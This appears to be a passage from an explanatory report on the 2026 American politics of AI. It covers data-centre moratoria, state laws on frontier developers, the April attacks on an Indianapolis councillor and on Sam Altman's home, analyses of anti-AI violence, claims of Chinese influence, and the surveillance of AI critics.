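Borwein and colleagues' survey of Americans and Canadians, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, found sharper divisions because it asked about jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who felt threatened wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education and retraining. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit this division, which already partly follows party lines.

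The three results are compatible. People in both parties can want AI regulated and still disagree about whether regulation should protect an accountant's job or pay for her to retrain. In the midterms, Democratic candidates took up data centres about a year before the vote, and Republicans such as Abbott followed late. Opposition crosses party lines for now. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found it among 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. If the new Democratic governors champion moratoria, that 15-point gap could widen, because some Republicans may start to defend data centres in response.

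### Buildings are easier to reach than models

Most of these preferences are about what AI does, but voters mainly got to decide where the computers go. American towns have controlled land use for a century. A resident can collect signatures, change the city charter and stop a project within a year, without understanding how AI training works. No town has similar power over AI models. Trenton can ban a data centre that needs 30 megawatts, but its residents can still use any chatbot, and an AI agent running in another state can break into the town's computers.

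States can regulate the companies more directly, through laws on *frontier developers*, the firms that train the most capable models. California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. But neither state requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, whereas a small town in Ohio can refuse to let a data centre be built.

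The federal government has made the imbalance worse. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to override many of them. He told officials to exempt most state rules on data-centre infrastructure from that proposal, so the order mainly threatened rules on AI itself.

A local ban can give people who object to noise or bills what they want. It does much less for those who fear uncontrolled AI, because the developer can build in another state or country. Local bans could slow AI development only if enough places adopted them to make computing power scarce. Texas matters most, since it accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and Hinojosa's moratorium would cover the whole state. Even then, a moratorium would not make companies use more of their remaining capacity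 for safety testing.

Ohio campaigners are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment in 2027 that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. Legislators who would rather not govern AI by limiting the size of data centres could give the public more direct influence over the technology, for example by requiring independent tests before a release and publishing the results. That would meet the preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg measured and give people like the pharmacist an option other than voting to leave a paper mill empty.

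## Violence over AI, and opponents treated as a security threat

Nearly all American opposition to AI has been peaceful, and in November 2026 opponents of data centres won almost every local vote on them. But in April someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door, and four days later a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Politicians and industry groups have also begun to treat AI's critics, including some who have never threatened anyone, as a security problem.

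### Protest, sabotage, threats and terrorism

*Protest* is public opposition that doesn't hurt people or damage property. *Sabotage* is damaging or disabling property to stop others from using it. A *threat* is a statement meant to frighten someone with the prospect of harm, and it can be a crime even if the speaker never acts on it.

Terrorism has no agreed definition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined anti-AI violence in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider public.

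This definition leaves out most sabotage, including most of what the Luddites did. By early September 2026, people had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates. The analysis treats this as vandalism, and it may not have been directed at AI, because someone who smashes a police camera may object to being watched, whatever software it runs.

### The attacks of April 2026

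The councillor, Ron Gibson, was asleep at home with his eight-year-old son when the shooting began, shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. He publicly supported the project, which some residents opposed because of pollution and its water and power use. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation, but CSIS knew of no arrest by late October. The note is therefore almost the only evidence of a motive, and it doesn't show whether the attacker lived nearby or belonged to any group.

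In the San Francisco case, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, on 10 April. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They say he set fire to the outer gate of Sam Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's offices, about three miles away. The FBI says he tried to break down the doors there with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

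Officers said they found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning" on him, according to Local News Matters. The document allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

California charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports a possible sentence of 19 years to life. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm, so the firearm charge doesn't mean he had a gun.

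He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, has called the case "a property crime, at best" and says he was in a mental health crisis and didn't want to harm anyone. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The accusations against him were still unproven in October, when CSIS's analysis reported that he had also pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges.

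CSIS says both attacks fit its definition of terrorism, which requires an intention to kill. That is plausible, since 13 shots at the door of an occupied house could easily have killed someone. But Moreno-Gama's lawyer denies that his client intended to kill, and nobody has identified the attacker in Indianapolis. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor in San Francisco, was more careful. CNN quotes his full statement, in which he promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism *if* the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some reports left out this condition.

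### From isolated attacks to a campaign

CSIS thinks that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but it found no link between the two attacks, no organisation directing them, and no series of independent attackers inspiring one another.

The analysis describes several ways a cause can turn violent. People may decide that peaceful methods can't succeed. In South Africa, police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress. Some ANC members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing that sabotaged government buildings and infrastructure. Small groups, including online ones, can also encourage violence when members try to impress one another with extreme acts. An isolated attack becomes more dangerous if others copy its method and choice of target.

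Existing extremist movements may also take up opposition to AI. In Michigan and Texas, white supremacists have put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centres with attacks on Jews. This is the clearest example so far of anger about AI being turned against other people. It doesn't show that concern about AI made anybody antisemitic, because these groups were already hostile to Jews and added a popular complaint to their message.

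CSIS also gives reasons to expect less violence. The campaigns against nuclear power stayed mostly peaceful, despite some damage to property, and American parties and civic groups have already taken up many complaints about AI. The November ballots, held after the analysis came out, strengthen this point. American towns have voted out officials who approved data centres, an option Black South Africans didn't have under apartheid.

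That is less reassuring about people who fear human extinction, because local votes give them no say over AI models. They can lobby, sue, protest and vote in congressional elections, but they have won much less this way than opponents of data centres have won locally.

The variety of complaints about AI makes violence harder to predict. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that counterterrorism agencies usually look for known organisations, money transfers or a clear ideology. An attack on a data centre might involve none of these. The attacker could be a neighbour angry about a planning decision, or someone who thinks a machine took his job.

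CSIS recommends that the authorities watch for coordination, copied methods, open support for violence, and a spreading belief that protests and elections are useless. It also advises them to protect vulnerable people and buildings, keep political channels open, and not treat peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation. This is sensible advice, but loss of faith in protests and elections needs careful interpretation as a warning sign, because many people who say that voting is useless just don't vote, rather than turning to violence.

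### Who is to blame?

People who blame warnings of extinction for the attack can point to Moreno-Gama's writings. According to court filings, they described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He had also joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his roughly 34 messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous" (Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which has also issued grave warnings about AI, condemned the attack.

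If he wrote the document, this is good evidence that the fear of extinction shaped how he explained himself. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings caused the attack, because someone with psychosis might have found another reason to attack. More than 80 million American adults, a third of the total, see a high risk of extinction from AI, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

But a message can be harmless to nearly everyone and still cause some violence. If one listener in 50 million turned violent, a warning that reached 100 million people would produce two attackers on average. Any alarming message with a large audience carries this risk, even an accurate one, so campaigners have reason to reject violence clearly but not to keep quiet about a real danger. To justify killing an executive, someone who believes that AI threatens humanity would also have to believe other things,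 such as that the killing would stop the technology and that nothing else could. Both claims are easy to dispute, since a company can replace its chief executive and an attack would probably discredit the people trying to regulate AI.

A second explanation is the industry's own predictions. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. In August 2025, eight months before the attacks, the researcher Mauro Lubrano warned that job losses and the strain on power grids and the environment could feed anti-technology extremism, and that data centres could become targets (The National, 2025). *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, extends his framework and argues that AI is changing labour markets and institutions in ways that have historically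 preceded political violence.

Lubrano's warning about targets has been fairly accurate, though the Indianapolis attacker shot at a politician's home instead of a data centre. There is still little evidence for the cause he proposed. Nothing made public about either attack mentions a lost job, and the experiments that linked reading about AI replacing workers to lower trust in democracy didn't measure support for violence. The two explanations also overlap, because some AI executives have predicted both mass job losses and catastrophe.

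The third explanation is that people turn violent when nobody listens to them. The timing in Indianapolis fits, since the shooting came days after the commission approved the project over residents' objections. Residents elsewhere have had more reason to feel powerless. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board refused in 2025 to rezone farmland for a data centre, but the developer sued and the township settled, allowing the project to go ahead. Yet thousands of Americans have lost planning disputes without turning violent. And because there is no suspect in the Indianapolis shooting, nobody can tell whether the attacker had attended a meeting.

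Two cases are far too few to decide between these explanations. If the extinction warnings matter most, we would expect further attacks to target mainly AI laboratories and their leaders. If exclusion matters most, we would expect attacks to cluster where officials overrode local opposition and to become rarer where residents get a binding vote.

### The search for foreign influence

In June 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was behind the campaign against data centres. He relied partly on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, which blamed Chinese state media and a network of groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. Cotton accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy and natural resources, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence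 Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026). Three House Republicans sent a similar request to the FBI.

There is evidence that foreign governments are interested in the issue. *Whose AI?* (Roth, 2026) reports that Alethea, a company that sells advice on digital risks, counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June. That is about four a day across three countries, and only some were aimed at Americans. A policy analyst quoted in The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt* says OpenAI found people linked to Chinese influence operations using its models to stoke fear of data centres. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it can see how people use its models, so this is probably better evidence of intent than a count of news stories.

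Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* says Singham put $278 million into a set of nonprofits, some of which have campaigned against data centres. But these groups also campaign about Israel, Cuba and immigration, so the total doesn't show how much they spent opposing data centres, or whether Beijing directed any of that spending.

None of this shows that foreign propaganda changed many minds. Opponents were already blocking projects in 2024, and people can see what they pay for electricity without Chinese media telling them. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, told *The New York Times* that foreign actors were exploiting the debate rather than creating it, but Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed that some of the propaganda was working. When the letters went out in June, no federal agency had publicly confirmed Chinese influence. Senator Bernie Sanders,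 who had proposed a national moratorium, suggested that Cotton visit small Republican towns and ask people there about data centres.

### The Justice Department's warning

In mid-September the Justice Department issued a notice to "citizens and noncitizens". The journalist Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* that, under the notice, anyone who furthers the "goals" of a foreign power in "any public activity", including "public demonstrations", must notify the government or risk arrest and prosecution. He also quotes a threat of "criminal liability" for those who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power".

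The notice names no particular protests. Klippenstein infers that it is aimed at AI's critics because, two days earlier, President Trump had begun a series of posts blaming China for a treasonous conspiracy against AI. The inference is reasonable, but the timing could be a coincidence, and the notice's wording would also apply to protests about Iran or Gaza.

American laws on foreign agents generally apply to people who act at a foreign power's request or under its direction. A farmer who opposes a data centre because of its water use isn't a Chinese agent, even if the Chinese government would like him to win. If the notice applies only to people working under foreign direction, it largely restates existing law. Applying it to anyone whose views happen to help a foreign power would cover a great deal of ordinary politics, and the constitutional protection of free speech would be a serious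 obstacle to prosecution.

Roth worries that officials and companies will use reports of foreign influence as an excuse to dismiss genuine complaints. Whether an objection to higher bills is sound doesn't depend on whether Russian television has repeated it.

### Protection, surveillance and distrust

AI companies have good reason to protect their staff. AlterNet reports that leading firms are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism, and that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security company $4 million in a year, twice what it paid two years earlier.

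*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. The groups also want a "critical infrastructure" designation. The word "spying" is the headline's interpretation, and the effect of the change would depend on what the companies could share. Reporting a threat against an engineer's family could prevent a murder, but sharing a list of people who spoke at a zoning hearing would mostly frighten people away from hearings.

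Broad monitoring would also flag far more peaceful opponents than attackers, because there are so many more of them. Gallup's 71% figure suggests that about 190 million American adults would oppose a data centre in their area. Suppose that 100 of them were prepared to attack someone, and that a monitoring system caught 90 of those while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other opponents. It would flag about 190,000 harmless people, or more than 2,000 for every attacker it caught. The assumptions about attackers and accuracy are invented, but even a much more accurate system would produce mostly false alarms.

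Prosecution and surveillance might deter some attacks. A long prison sentence could put off someone who is weighing the risks, though probably not someone who is in a psychotic crisis or expects to die for the cause. Lubrano warns that watching peaceful protesters and silencing reasonable calls for regulation could push more people towards violence. The South African example supports him, but the apartheid government went much further than issuing a notice. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect or the backlash in the case of AI, so both are conjecture.

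People voted overwhelmingly for restrictions in November, which is weak evidence that the September notice didn't intimidate many of them. The evidence is weak because ballots are secret, and the people most likely to worry about such a warning are immigrants without citizenship, who can't vote. A better test would compare attendance at protests and public hearings before and after the notice, in places with many noncitizens and places with few.

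Congress could reduce the risk of a backlash by letting companies share information about a person only when there is a specific threat of violence, and by requiring an independent inspector to publish how often they share it. Investigators could still have pursued both of April's attackers under this rule, because one left a note and 13 bullets and the other allegedly carried a list of names.
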